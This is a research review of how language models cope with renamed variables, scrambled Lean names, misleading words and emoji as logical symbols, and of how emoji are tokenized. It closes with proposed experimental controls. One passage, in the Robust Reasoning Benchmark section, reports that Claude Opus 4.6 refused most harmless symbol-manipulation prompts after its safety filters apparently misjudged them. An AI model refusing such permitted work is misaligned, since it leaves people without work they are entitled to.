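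The loss rate is much lower when a model solves the originals reliably. On ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, one model solved 481 of the originals. With garbled names, it failed 35 of these but solved 13 that it had missed before. Its score fell by 4 percentage points, close to the Putnam average, but its loss rate was 7%, a fifth of the Putnam average. The loss rate also depends on the form of the answer, and in PutnamGAP the average for renaming was 40% on proof problems and 24% on calculations. The grader was told to fail a proof for any gap or slip, however small, but to focus on the final answer in a calculation, so a minor flaw is more likely to change a proof's grade.

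The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered a sample of 100 problems, and between 85 and 87 of them had usable answers in both the original and a given renamed version. The paper reports accuracies and exact McNemar p-values. Only one combination of lost and gained problems fits each pair of figures, so we can work out the counts in the table below.

| Version | Originals solved | Lost | Gained | Drop (points) | p |
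|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 51 of 86 | 9 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Unrelated | 50 of 86 | 11 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.48 |
| Misleading | 51 of 87 | 14 | 7 | 8.0 | 0.19 |
| Garbled | 50 of 85 | 13 | 3 | 11.8 | 0.02 |

Garbled names lowered scores much more here than in the main study. But the test used so few problems that the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 21 points, and the p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence because it is the lowest of four. The result still gives some reason to doubt that newer models have overcome this weakness.

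### Drifting from an earlier solution

Hao and colleagues also examined how the models' solutions changed. They took a model's correct solution to an original problem and its attempt at a renamed version, and replaced the variables in both with the same placeholders, so that different names would not count as differences. Then they calculated the overlap

J = (tokens found in both solutions) / (tokens found in at least one of them),

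where each distinct token counts once. When both attempts were correct, the median overlap was 0.48. For solutions to two different problems it was about 0.2.

Failed attempts overlapped less with the model's own earlier solution than successful ones did. The difference averaged 0.75 standard deviations and was in the same direction for every model and every kind of renaming. For overlap with the expert solution, the difference was only 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that a model that fails after a renaming has departed from its own earlier reasoning.

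This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the new names caused the drift. Two correct solutions to a problem will usually resemble each other more than a correct solution resembles a wrong one, whatever the variables are called. To find out whether the new names have any effect, one would have to measure the same difference between two runs of the original problem.

The researchers also argue that failures in a changed setting are of another kind, because those attempts drift from the expert's plan. But they could compare these attempts only with the expert solution, since the model's earlier solution was to a different problem. By that comparison, the difference is 0.35 standard deviations for the changed setting and 0.23 for renaming, which is not much of a contrast.

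The comparison leaves out attempts that were very short or less than a quarter as long as the model's earlier solution. Such attempts were rare for most models, but they made up 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures with misleading names and only 1% of its failures with unrelated names. Hao and colleagues suggest that the misleading names led the model to give up, but an answer cut short by a technical fault would look the same.

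### The opening of an expert solution

Next, the researchers tested whether models could solve the problems they had failed if given the start of a solution. They asked four models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to try again with the problem alone, with the opening of the model's own earlier solution in the new names, or with the opening of the expert solution. Each opening stopped at the first equation, or earlier to avoid revealing the answer. The table shows the percentage of failed attempts that succeeded on the retry.

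| Version | Problem alone | Own opening | Expert opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 27 | 31 | 44 |
| Unrelated | 23 | 31 | 41 |
| Misleading | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| Garbled | 24 | 23 | 35 |
| Changed setting | 16 | – | 23 |

The expert's opening clearly helped with the renamed problems. In 90 cases, a model succeeded with it and failed without it, and the reverse happened in 28. The model's own opening had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It helped in 63 cases and hurt in 44.

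Hao and colleagues read a sample of the expert openings and found that they often named the form of the answer or committed to a method. Such hints would probably help with any hard problem, renamed or not, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of renaming. If the new names had kept a model from finding an approach it knew, its own opening would probably help about as much as an expert's, though the model's opening often stopped before it had chosen a method.

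The paper also overstates its claim that expert openings rescue failures after renaming but not after a change of setting. With the changed setting, the opening helped in 15 cases and hurt in 6, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 versus 3.2 to 1 for the renamed problems. The result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it is based on 21 informative cases, compared with 118 for the renamed problems.

A small test with o3 gives more direct evidence about the effect of the names. On 100 problems with garbled names, o3 scored 48% with the usual prompt and 58% with a short hint to rename the variables to clear symbols first. A longer instruction, which also required a written summary of the renaming, gave 53%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the hint is easy to add and would be worth trying on a larger set.

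### Scrambled names in Lean

Li's test comes closer to a full substitution in a formal proof because it renames even the operators and axioms. For example, "succ", the function that takes each number to the next one, might become a random string such as "x∂7q". But Lean's own commands keep their names, including "induction" and "rw", which rewrites an expression using an equation. The structure of arithmetic also stays the same. A model still has a starting object, a function that produces the next one and a command for induction, which is a fairly strong hint.

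Each model made five attempts at every exercise at each of six noise levels, or 2,040 attempts in all. The table shows the p-values for the changes in accuracy and response time across the six levels.

| Model | Li's category | p for accuracy | p for response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
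| GPT-5 | reasoning | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | mathematical, with reasoning | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate at the 0.05 level, and the other three models did not. Li concludes that the general models depended on the meanings of the names, while the reasoning models could work from the logic alone. The paper shows the success rates only in a graph and gives no figures for the size of any drop.

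Every model took longer to answer when the names were scrambled. Li suggests that the models had to search harder or rebuild the context. If so, the reasoning models may have kept up their accuracy partly by doing more work. But a string of random characters usually takes more tokens than an ordinary word, and processing more tokens takes longer even if the reasoning is no harder. Response times also depend on how busy the company's servers are. Counting the steps in each model's reasoning would be more informative than measuring the time.

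### Do reasoning models cope better?

Li used a one-way analysis of variance to test whether the average scores at the six levels differed by more than the variation between runs would explain. A non-significant result (a high p-value) means that chance could account for the differences. The new names could still have caused a drop too small to stand out from that variation.

Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average of five runs then has a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5. If the model scored 60% with the original names and 56% with random ones, a 95% interval for the drop would run from about −1 to 9 points. That includes no drop at all and also a drop of 9 points, which would matter a good deal. (These numbers are invented, since the paper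 doesn't state the real ones.)

The choice of test makes a modest drop harder to detect. The analysis ignores the order of the six levels, so it can miss a steady decline that a test for a trend would find. It also uses only the overall score of each run, although comparing each theorem with its own scrambled version would remove much of the noise.

The p-values also don't show that the two groups of models differ. GPT-5's p-value (0.086) isn't far from GPT-4o's (0.024), and the two models could have lost similar amounts of accuracy even though only GPT-4o's result is below the threshold. To show that reasoning models cope better, Li would have to compare the drops in accuracy directly. Even then, the comparison would cover only two general models and three reasoning models, which differ in age, size and maker as well as in training. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is strong evidence that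 scrambled names affected that model, but the claim that reasoning models cope better is still a plausible guess.

PutnamGAP doesn't show a clean division between general and reasoning models. With garbled names, GPT-4.1, a general model, lost 2.3 of its 24.9 points, and o3, a reasoning model, lost 4.7 of its 51.5, which is about 9% of the original accuracy in both cases. The reasoning model o4-mini lost only 3%. GPT-4o lost 28%, but its starting score was so low that this figure is very uncertain.

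DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of Li's apparently robust models, also seems sensitive to other changes of form. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested it on pairs of equivalent Lean statements with differences such as reordered arguments, a slightly rearranged formula or alternative notation. In some pairs, the model proved one statement almost every time and the other almost never. These rewrites go beyond renaming, and such large differences are not typical. But they show how an average over many theorems can look stable even when the model's chance of proving a particular theorem has changed a lot.

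Olejniczak and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard than equal average scores. A model should be equally likely to prove any two equivalent statements. They also describe a way to get closer to this standard without retraining the model. The model divides its attempts among several equivalent wordings of a theorem, and Lean checks whether any of the proofs is valid. Compared with using the same number of attempts on one wording, dividing them made the results less dependent on the wording and raised the number of theorems proved.

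### Newer models

No published renaming test seems to cover the strongest models available in December 2026. Two recent projects include renaming among several other changes, but don't isolate its effect on leading models. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one problem after rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added, but neither drop came from renaming. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) mainly measures robustness by a model's largest accuracy drop across all the kinds of change, which doesn't show how much renaming contributed. It tested four small models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

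*INDUCTION* (2026) includes a small test of the effect of renaming alone in formal logic. Its problems ask a model to find a logical formula that fits given structures. In 30 of them, the researchers replaced P, Q, R and S with Foo, Bar, Blorp and Wump, and renamed the objects too. Gemini 3's correct answers fell from 12 to 10, while GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 22. A change of two in 30 problems means very little, but these results make a large drop in accuracy unlikely.

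The most careful recent test, *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), uses formal specifications instead of proofs. Models read an English description of a system and describe its behaviour in TLA+, a language engineers use to find design errors. A program then explores the states the system can reach and checks whether the specification is correct. On 111 tasks, random names lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9.2% to 7.0% for GPT-5.

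Most of this drop came from the grading. The checker looked for certain properties by name, and 78 of the task descriptions didn't mention all the names it needed. For instance, one task required a property called TypeOK, a common name that a model that knows TLA+ might guess. In the renamed version, the checker looked for "Octvcq", which nobody could guess. Claude solved 11.3% of these 78 tasks in the original version and none after the renaming.

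Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by what each specification does, regardless of the names it uses, for the 90 tasks where this was possible. Claude's accuracy was 38.4% with the original names and 35.3% with the random ones, a drop of 3.1 points (95% interval −0.9 to 7.3). GPT-5 scored 10.9% in both versions. They also ran an equivalence test, which a claim of "no change" requires, and GPT-5's two scores were equal to within 5 points. But 5 points is almost half of GPT-5's accuracy, so the test could have missed a serious loss.

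Another experiment in the study controlled which tasks the models had trained on. The researchers split the 111 tasks into two halves and trained one copy each of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B on each half, so every task was familiar to one copy of each model and new to the other. On the new tasks, random names still lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4) and Gemma's by 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9).

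For Qwen, at least, renaming hurt performance even on tasks that were not in this extra training. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this loss entirely to the difficulty of working with unfamiliar names, rather than to memory. That probably explains most of the loss, but the specifications come from public websites, so either model could have seen some of them in its original training.

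## Does the choice of emoji change the result?

The choice of emoji probably changes the result, though nobody seems to have compared different emoji in the same proof. An emoji's usual meaning may conflict with its role in the proof, as it would if ➕ stood for "implies". Some emoji may also be harder for a model to read, because a tokenizer can split one emoji into several tokens, some of which also appear in other emoji. The evidence comes from tests with words, punctuation and scrambled text.

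### Sums disguised as questions

De Leeuw and colleagues tested the effect of meaning with their disguised additions. With "capital" for 2, "France" for the plus sign, a comma for 6 and other words for the remaining symbols, the sum 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, and a model that answers "Paris" has used the words' ordinary meanings instead of the assigned ones.

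Every condition used the same five addition problems, and only the symbols changed. Each model answered each problem ten times, so every score below covers 50 answers. Of the four models, only o1 and r1 are reasoning models.

| What the symbols were | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
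| Words forming a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words forming a request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words forming a question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

o1 missed only three answers in the whole experiment, and each time it answered the question instead of the sum. GPT-4o always attempted the sum but increasingly got it wrong. In the hardest condition, r1 attempted the sum in 74% of its answers, answered the question in 10% and did neither in 16%.

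Only the two reasoning models answered the question or request. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that writing out the working repeats the misleading words and so strengthens their effect. That may be true of r1, but o1 also writes out its working and had the best scores of the four models.

### Two columns that match

GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in the last four rows, which is suspicious. If the two models had the same chance of success in each of those conditions and all their answers were independent, all four scores would match about once in 10,000 tries. The match is less surprising if each model nearly always solved some of the sums and nearly always missed the others, because 60% and 40% would then mean three and two sums out of five. But the models behaved differently, since r1 often failed to attempt the sum and GPT-4o never did.

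The paper's significance tests mark the two models' results as the same in these four conditions, but they don't rule out that someone copied a column into the wrong place. The tests seem to use only the totals in the table, so they would repeat such an error. For example, the p-value for GPT-4o's fall from 94% to 90% is 0.159, exactly what a paired t-test gives if the model lost two correct answers and gained none. The other p-values fit the same pattern of losses without gains, apart from a couple of likely misprints. Real answers vary from run to run, so they would almost certainly include some gains. The tests also imply a score of 84% for v3 in the hardest condition, where the table has 88%.

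One column may be a copy of the other, or the match may be a coincidence. A recount of the researchers' published data could show which. Until then, the results for o1 and v3 are better evidence. Those two models lost accuracy only when the symbols formed a request or a question.

Even that loss may not entirely reflect difficulty with symbols. The words "answer in one word" look like an instruction, so the prompt seems to contain two different requests. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases could test something other than symbol manipulation. An emoji proof contains no requests, so the closest condition is probably the one with unrelated words. No model scored more than 6 points lower in that condition than it did with meaningless strings.

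The researchers also tried a few of the requests and questions on o3, a newer reasoning model. In the example they show, o3 recognized the disguised sum about France but answered 9496. This is 3425 + 6071, so o3 probably skipped the 8 in 34825. The symbol for 8 was the word "the", which is easier to overlook in a sentence than a digit is in a number. This is only one answer from one model, but it shows how a misleading symbol could spoil a calculation even when the model identifies the task correctly.

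### Familiar and unfamiliar operators

A familiar symbol can also help. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) used ten puzzles about number words from linguistics competitions. The solver sees some numbers in an unknown language and has to work out the system. Languages build numbers in different ways, usually without naming the operation. French "vingt-neuf" is 20 + 9, while the Bengali word for 29 comes from 30 − 1.

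The researchers replaced the number words with single letters or nonsense words and wrote the operation in four ways:

- no operator, as in A B
- a familiar sign, as in A + B
- an unfamiliar symbol, as in A α B
- an unfamiliar word, as in A xebrut B

OpenAI's o1-mini and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters tried each puzzle five times. With familiar signs, o1-mini solved essentially every puzzle. An unfamiliar symbol or word gave no large, reliable improvement over having no operator at all. When the numbers were nonsense words too, an unfamiliar operator word lowered the average score, perhaps because the models couldn't tell it apart from the numbers.

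The comparison is unfair to the models, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that they depend on familiar operators. A solver who sees a plus sign knows to add, while one who sees α has to work out the operation without a symbol key, as in the calculations of Ma and colleagues. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which human solvers also found such puzzles harder when the operator was an unfamiliar word. An emoji proof that comes with its axioms doesn't have this problem.

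### When an old meaning persists

Models sometimes give a symbol its usual technical meaning when the user intends another. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False Friends in the Shell*, studied this with emoticons, faces and marks made from ordinary punctuation, such as :-) or ~. In their opening example, a user asks an AI agent to delete a temporary directory and adds a tilde to sound friendly. The agent deletes the user's home directory instead, because that is what ~ means on the command line.

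The researchers wrote 3,757 test cases of this kind and gave them to six models. On average, 38.6% of the responses contained code that didn't do what the user wanted. For five of the six models, more than 91% of these wrong responses were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them. The error rate would be much lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked emoticons that overlap with code. Some errors may have been ordinary coding mistakes, since the measure counts any code that does the wrong thing.

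A warning did little to help. On a sample of 210 cases, the researchers told the models that the user likes emoticons and not to confuse emoticons with code. The error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 39.1% to 35.2%, but that of GLM-4.6 rose from 49.0% to 52.6%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that defining ➕ as "implies" in the prompt will remove its old meaning.

Most emoji can't cause this exact confusion. The frog emoji, for example, has its own Unicode number and no built-in meaning in any common programming language. But ➕, ➖ and ➡ closely resemble mathematical signs.

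### What 🔥 and ➕ might do in a proof

Nobody has tested ➕ or ➡ in a proof, so these predictions are inferred from the experiments above. If ➕ replaces the implication arrow, a model that reads it as addition may swap the two sides and conclude (🌵 ➕ 🐸) from (🐸 ➕ 🌵). Swapping is valid for a sum, but "P implies Q" doesn't give "Q implies P". A model that reads ➕ as "and" may conclude 🐸 from (🐸 ➕ 🌵), which is also invalid for implication. The heavy arrow ➡ would instead help the model, because it already suggests implication.

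🔥 has no role in logic, so as a variable it would probably do less harm than an emoji that does. The bigger risk is that several emoji together may form a plausible statement. If 🔥 and 💨 are both variables, a model may read (🔥 🚲 💨) as "fire makes smoke" and use that as a known fact, although it isn't in the proof. De Leeuw and colleagues found a similar effect with words, which did more damage when they formed a request or question than when they were unrelated.

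The choice of emoji may have little effect when better models work on harder problems. On the PutnamGAP competition problems, misleading variable names lowered accuracy about as much as garbled ones.

### From a picture to tokens

A text model never sees the picture of a rocket. It receives a list of token numbers, which the tokenizer produces in three steps.

A computer represents each emoji by its Unicode number, which is U+1F680 for the rocket 🚀. An encoding called UTF-8 then turns that number into bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two base-16 digits, from 00 to FF. UTF-8 uses one byte for the letter P, three for → and four for most pictorial emoji. The rocket becomes F0 9F 9A 80.

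Third, the tokenizer splits the bytes into tokens from its vocabulary. Most developers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with the 256 possible bytes, find the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text, add it as a new token, and repeat many thousands of times. Common strings get their own tokens. For example, *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* (2025) notes that GPT-4o's vocabulary has a single token for "modernization" with a space in front. Rare characters remain split into several tokens, but the tokenizer can encode any character because its vocabulary contains every byte, as *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) explains.

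Cook (2025), in *chatgpt tokens and unicode*, ran the rocket through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models in the spade experiment. The tokenizer's name is cl100k_base, and according to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-4 uses it too. It turned the rocket into three tokens:

| Token number | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 9468 | F0 9F |
| 248 | 9A |
| 222 | 80 |

Cook gives only the token numbers, not the bytes. In this tokenizer, the numbers 0 to 255 stand for single bytes, so 248 and 222 must stand for the last two bytes, and 9468 covers the first two.

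The result depends on the tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as cl100k_base, so it has room to give more characters their own token. Curly quotation marks, for example, took two tokens each in GPT-2 and take one in GPT-4o.

### Emoji that share tokens

Unicode usually gives related characters nearby numbers, and nearby numbers often have the same first bytes:

| Character | Bytes |
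|---|---|
| 🚀 | F0 9F 9A 80 |
| 🚲 | F0 9F 9A B2 |
| 🐸 | F0 9F 90 B8 |
| 🐱 | F0 9F 90 B1 |
| 🌵 | F0 9F 8C B5 |
| ♠ | E2 99 A0 |
| → | E2 86 92 |

The bicycle and rocket emoji differ only in their last byte, so cl100k_base will start both with the same two tokens, 9468 and 248, unless its vocabulary has a longer token that fits the bicycle. The frog and cat emoji also share their first three bytes with each other.

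Letters can have the same problem. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) show how cl100k_base splits the opening of the Rigveda, an ancient Sanskrit text. Several different letters begin with the same token, which stands for the bytes E0 A4 and isn't a character by itself. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) describes similar repetition in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

It isn't clear how much the way emoji are split into tokens matters in a proof. A model can tell P from Q by a single token, but to tell 🚲 from 🚀 it has to combine several, because the early ones are the same for both. In an emoji proof, almost every symbol could begin with the same token, which might make it harder to find the matching parts of two formulas. Models handle Japanese and Hindi well, so they can clearly learn to combine such tokens, but common letters in those languages appear far more often in training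 data than emoji do in logical formulas.

De Leeuw and colleagues' results with meaningless strings suggest that extra tokens alone needn't hurt performance much. A string such as "rcxxy" probably takes more tokens than an everyday word, yet all four models scored best with these strings. But those sums had at most 12 symbols, while even the short proof of (P → P) has 41 variables and arrows.

### Invisible characters

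Some emoji contain characters that a reader can't see. The variation selector U+FE0F makes a spade coloured, and EmojiFYI's *Text vs Emoji Presentation Selectors* describes a second selector, U+FE0E, for the plain version. Each adds three bytes, so the plain spade, E2 99 A0, becomes E2 99 A0 EF B8 8F when coloured.

Some emoji, such as the spade, can be written with or without a variation selector, an invisible character that requests the coloured version. If the axioms contain the coloured spade and the hypotheses the plain one, the two may look almost the same on the screen, but a program that compares strings will treat them as different and reject every use of modus ponens that mixes them. The model may also drop the selector in its own proof. The experimenter can avoid both problems by removing all selectors from the prompt, and from the answer before checking it.

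Joined emoji take even more bytes. The astronaut 🧑‍🚀 is a person, an invisible joiner (U+200D) and a rocket, which together take 11 bytes, and the last four are the same as those of 🚀. If the astronaut stands for P and the rocket for Q, a program that translates the proof back by replacing every rocket first will turn each astronaut into a person followed by a joiner and a Q. Skin tones cause a similar problem, because the colour is a separate character after the hand or face.

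Software for analysing text has often mishandled these sequences. *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools* (2021) found that some tools split joined emoji and listed the invisible joiner as a separate word. *Data interference* (2025) found 47 cases in one program where parts of emoji were split from their sequences. Researchers use such software to divide text into words. Language models use different tokenizers, but a grading program that relies on one of these tools could make the same errors. It is simplest to use only emoji that consist of a single character.

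### Characters that come out broken

A model can also write an incomplete emoji. If it writes token 9468 (the bytes F0 9F) and then a space, the emoji is left unfinished, and most software shows the replacement character � instead. Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can always produce invalid text if its vocabulary contains a token that isn't valid text by itself, because the model could write just that token.

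Sometimes the model writes an emoji correctly but the software displays it incorrectly. A chat program often converts each token to text as soon as it arrives. If it converts the rocket's three tokens separately, it shows replacement characters (�), whereas converting them together would give 🚀. Firestone and colleagues trace this bug through several widely used programs for running language models, including vLLM. In an emoji test, the bug could make a correct proof look like nonsense. The experimenter should convert the complete answer at once and count any remaining � separately from errors of logic.

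### Failing to read and failing to reason

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to separate these two kinds of failure. They rewrote the problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, in 13 reversible ways, none of which used emoji. Some rewrites changed words, for example by writing 3(p) for p or using "most" to mean "least". Others reversed the letters of each word, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or laid the text out in a grid for the model to read in a zigzag.

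Each prompt described the rewrite or included the new definitions, and instructed the model to recover the original problem before solving it. The model doesn't have to infer how the text was altered, which removes one possible cause of failure, but it still has to decode the text correctly and solve the problem.

These are the average accuracy drops for five of the eight models:

| Model | Average drop |
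|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B | 55% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. It declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the researchers suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts to get round its rules. An emoji test could trigger the same filters, so a refusal shouldn't count as a failed proof.

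Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of rewrite. Models did fairly well with changed words, the rewrite closest to symbol substitution with a key. Rewrites that broke words into separate letters were much harder for the open models, and Qwen3 scored 0% when two problems were mixed letter by letter. Gemini solved 98% of the problems when the text snaked across a grid row by row, but 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same in both layouts, so the extra failures must have started with reading the text.

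Some of the failures may have occurred because the models could write at most 32,000 tokens in these tests. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. Many of its attempts probably reached the limit.

To separate reading from reasoning, the researchers then gave models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. This requires no decoding, but the model's earlier solutions remain in its context as it works. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, while Claude and all five open models became less accurate. Golikov and colleagues conclude that earlier steps interfere with later ones.

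That could plausibly explain why a model might decode a problem correctly and still fail to solve it. But the experiment doesn't show how often this happened with the rewritten problems, because solving three other problems is a different task from decoding one.

A more direct method would be to score the decoded text as well as the answer. If a model decodes a share d of the problems correctly, solves a share a of those, and solves a share b of the rest, its accuracy is

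d × a + (1 − d) × b.

Suppose a hypothetical model solves 90% of the originals and 54% of the altered versions. If it decodes 60% of the altered versions correctly, solves 90% of those and solves none of the rest, then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and decoding errors explain the whole drop. If it decodes everything correctly and still solves only 54%, the drop comes from something after decoding. The experimenter could then paste the decoded problem into a new conversation. If the model now solves it, the effort of decoding probably interfered the first time.

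### Controls for meaning and reading

The models that failed to recognize the spade as the arrow's replacement may have associated the spade with playing cards, or they may have had trouble with its tokens. Testing only one symbol can't distinguish between these explanations.

An experimenter can test whether what an emoji usually means affects the result by swapping the roles of two emoji. In the first version, ➡ stands for "implies" and ➕ for "and", and the second version swaps them. Both versions contain the same emoji, so if the model does worse on the second, the emoji's usual meanings are the likely cause. The theorems need to use both operators, and the two emoji should take the same number of tokens. ➡ and ➕ are a promising pair because their UTF-8 encodings, E2 9E A1 and E2 9E 95, differ only in the last byte.

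The curly loop ➰ has the bytes E2 9E B0 and no obvious meaning in logic, so it could serve as a neutral symbol. Comparing ➡ with ➰ would show how much a helpful meaning raises accuracy, and comparing ➕ with ➰ would show how much a conflicting one lowers it.

The experimenter can test reading by keeping the meaning neutral and varying the tokens. One version would use emoji that are single tokens for the model, and another would use emoji that take three. The experimenter can then use nonsense words of matched length to check whether any difference is specific to emoji. Bhattacharya and colleagues made theirs by joining short tokens from the models' own vocabularies, but the finished word needs checking because the tokenizer may split it in different places. A rare letter would also work. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a word in which the tokenizer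 of OpenAI's gpt-oss models splits the Ukrainian letter ґ into two tokens.

To test the effect of shared tokens separately, the experimenter can compare a proof that uses 🐸 and 🐱 as its variables with the same proof using 🐸 and 🌵. If the model confuses the frog with the cat more often than with the cactus, shared tokens may be the cause. But frogs and cats are also animals, so the experimenter should add a pair that is close in bytes but unrelated in meaning, such as the balloon 🎈 (F0 9F 8E 88) and the guitar 🎸 (F0 9F 8E B8).

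A copying task is a useful first check. The model copies a long line, such as the first line of the proof of (P → P), and then uses a key to rewrite it in letters. If it makes mistakes, its failed proofs are weak evidence about its logic. A model that copies perfectly can at least tell the symbols apart, although it may still lose track of them in a longer proof.

The mistakes in the proofs also help identify the cause. Swapping the sides of (🐸 ➕ 🌵) suggests that the model is treating ➕ as a plus sign, especially if it doesn't make the same mistake with ➰. An emoji that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a cat or rocket, suggests a problem with tokens. Putting the wrong formula in an axiom slot could have either cause, or neither, since models also make that mistake in standard notation.

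## How can a model follow rules for a symbol it has not seen in that role?

A model can follow rules for an unfamiliar symbol by comparing it with other symbols in the prompt. If the axioms and the hypotheses both contain a bicycle emoji, the model can match one bicycle with another even if it has never seen a bicycle stand for "implies". Researchers have found parts of several language models that do this kind of matching in short puzzles, but nobody seems to have looked for them in a model writing an emoji proof.

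### One use of modus ponens

In the seven-line emoji proof, modus ponens first gives line 4. The prompt contains the rule "from (φ 🚲 ψ) and φ, conclude ψ", and the model already has these two lines:

- Line 2: (🌵 🚲 🎈)
- Line 3: ((🌵 🚲 🎈) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🎈)))

To write line 4 by following the rule, the model has to:

1. Link the bicycles in line 3 to the bicycle in the rule.
2. Match line 3 with the pattern (φ 🚲 ψ). Line 3 has four bicycles, and the brackets show that the second one joins its two halves. So φ is (🌵 🚲 🎈) and ψ is (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🎈)).
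3. Find φ among the earlier lines. It is line 2.
4. Write out ψ, one token at a time, in the new symbols.

To use an axiom, the model also has to choose a formula for each Greek letter. The other steps only require finding matching strings and copying the right one.

### Attention

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head computes three shorter lists for every token: a query (what to look for), a key (what the token can be found by) and a value (the information to pass on). The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j, or to itself, is

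wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of a query, the sum covers all tokens up to i, and q · k means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The head averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after some further processing, to the list for token i.

If the queries and keys both encode the token's identity, a token will tend to give a high attention weight to earlier copies of itself. This can work for a bicycle emoji as well as for an arrow, although the model may first have to combine several tokens that represent a single emoji.

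Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier copy of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. Suppose the model has written (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 in line 4. A head that matches only the bicycle will find a cactus, a balloon and an opening bracket after earlier bicycles. A head that matches the last two symbols, 🌵 🚲, will find only balloons, and a balloon is the correct next symbol. So once a model has started a line correctly, it can finish much of it by copying.

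### Patterns of random tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied puzzles that require slightly more than copying. An emoji version would be 🐸 🌵 🐸, then 🎈 🎸 🎈, then 🐱 🚲 and a gap. The pattern is ABA, so the answer is 🐱. Other puzzles use the pattern ABB. The real puzzles used random tokens such as "iac" and "ilege", and Llama-3.1 70B solved 95% of them after two examples.

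The researchers propose that the model works in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens in each example and label them A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict whether A or B comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" fetch the token with that label in the unfinished example.

To test this, they used activation patching, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one prompt into another. These two prompts contain the same tokens and have the same answer, but follow different patterns:

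| Pattern | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 🐸 🌵 🐸 | 🎈 🎸 🎈 | 🐱 🚲 | 🐱 |
| ABB | 🌵 🐸 🐸 | 🎸 🎈 🎈 | 🚲 🐱 | 🐱 |

Suppose we take a head's output at the last token of each example in the ABB prompt and copy it into the ABA prompt. If the output represents only the token, the answer should stay the same, because both prompts have a frog and a balloon in those places. If it represents the label, the answer should move from 🐱 towards 🚲. The size of the effect is

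s = [f\*(🚲) − f\*(🐱)] − [f(🚲) − f(🐱)],

where f is the model's score for a possible next token before patching and f\* is its score afterwards.

A fairly small set of the model's 5,120 heads had a significant effect in the expected direction. When the researchers switched off the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers to get the same result. They also trained a simple program to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the early and middle heads, and it was more than 98% accurate on puzzles made from entirely different tokens.

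Nine of the 13 models they examined had all three types of head. The other four were old GPT-2 models, which also did badly on the puzzles.

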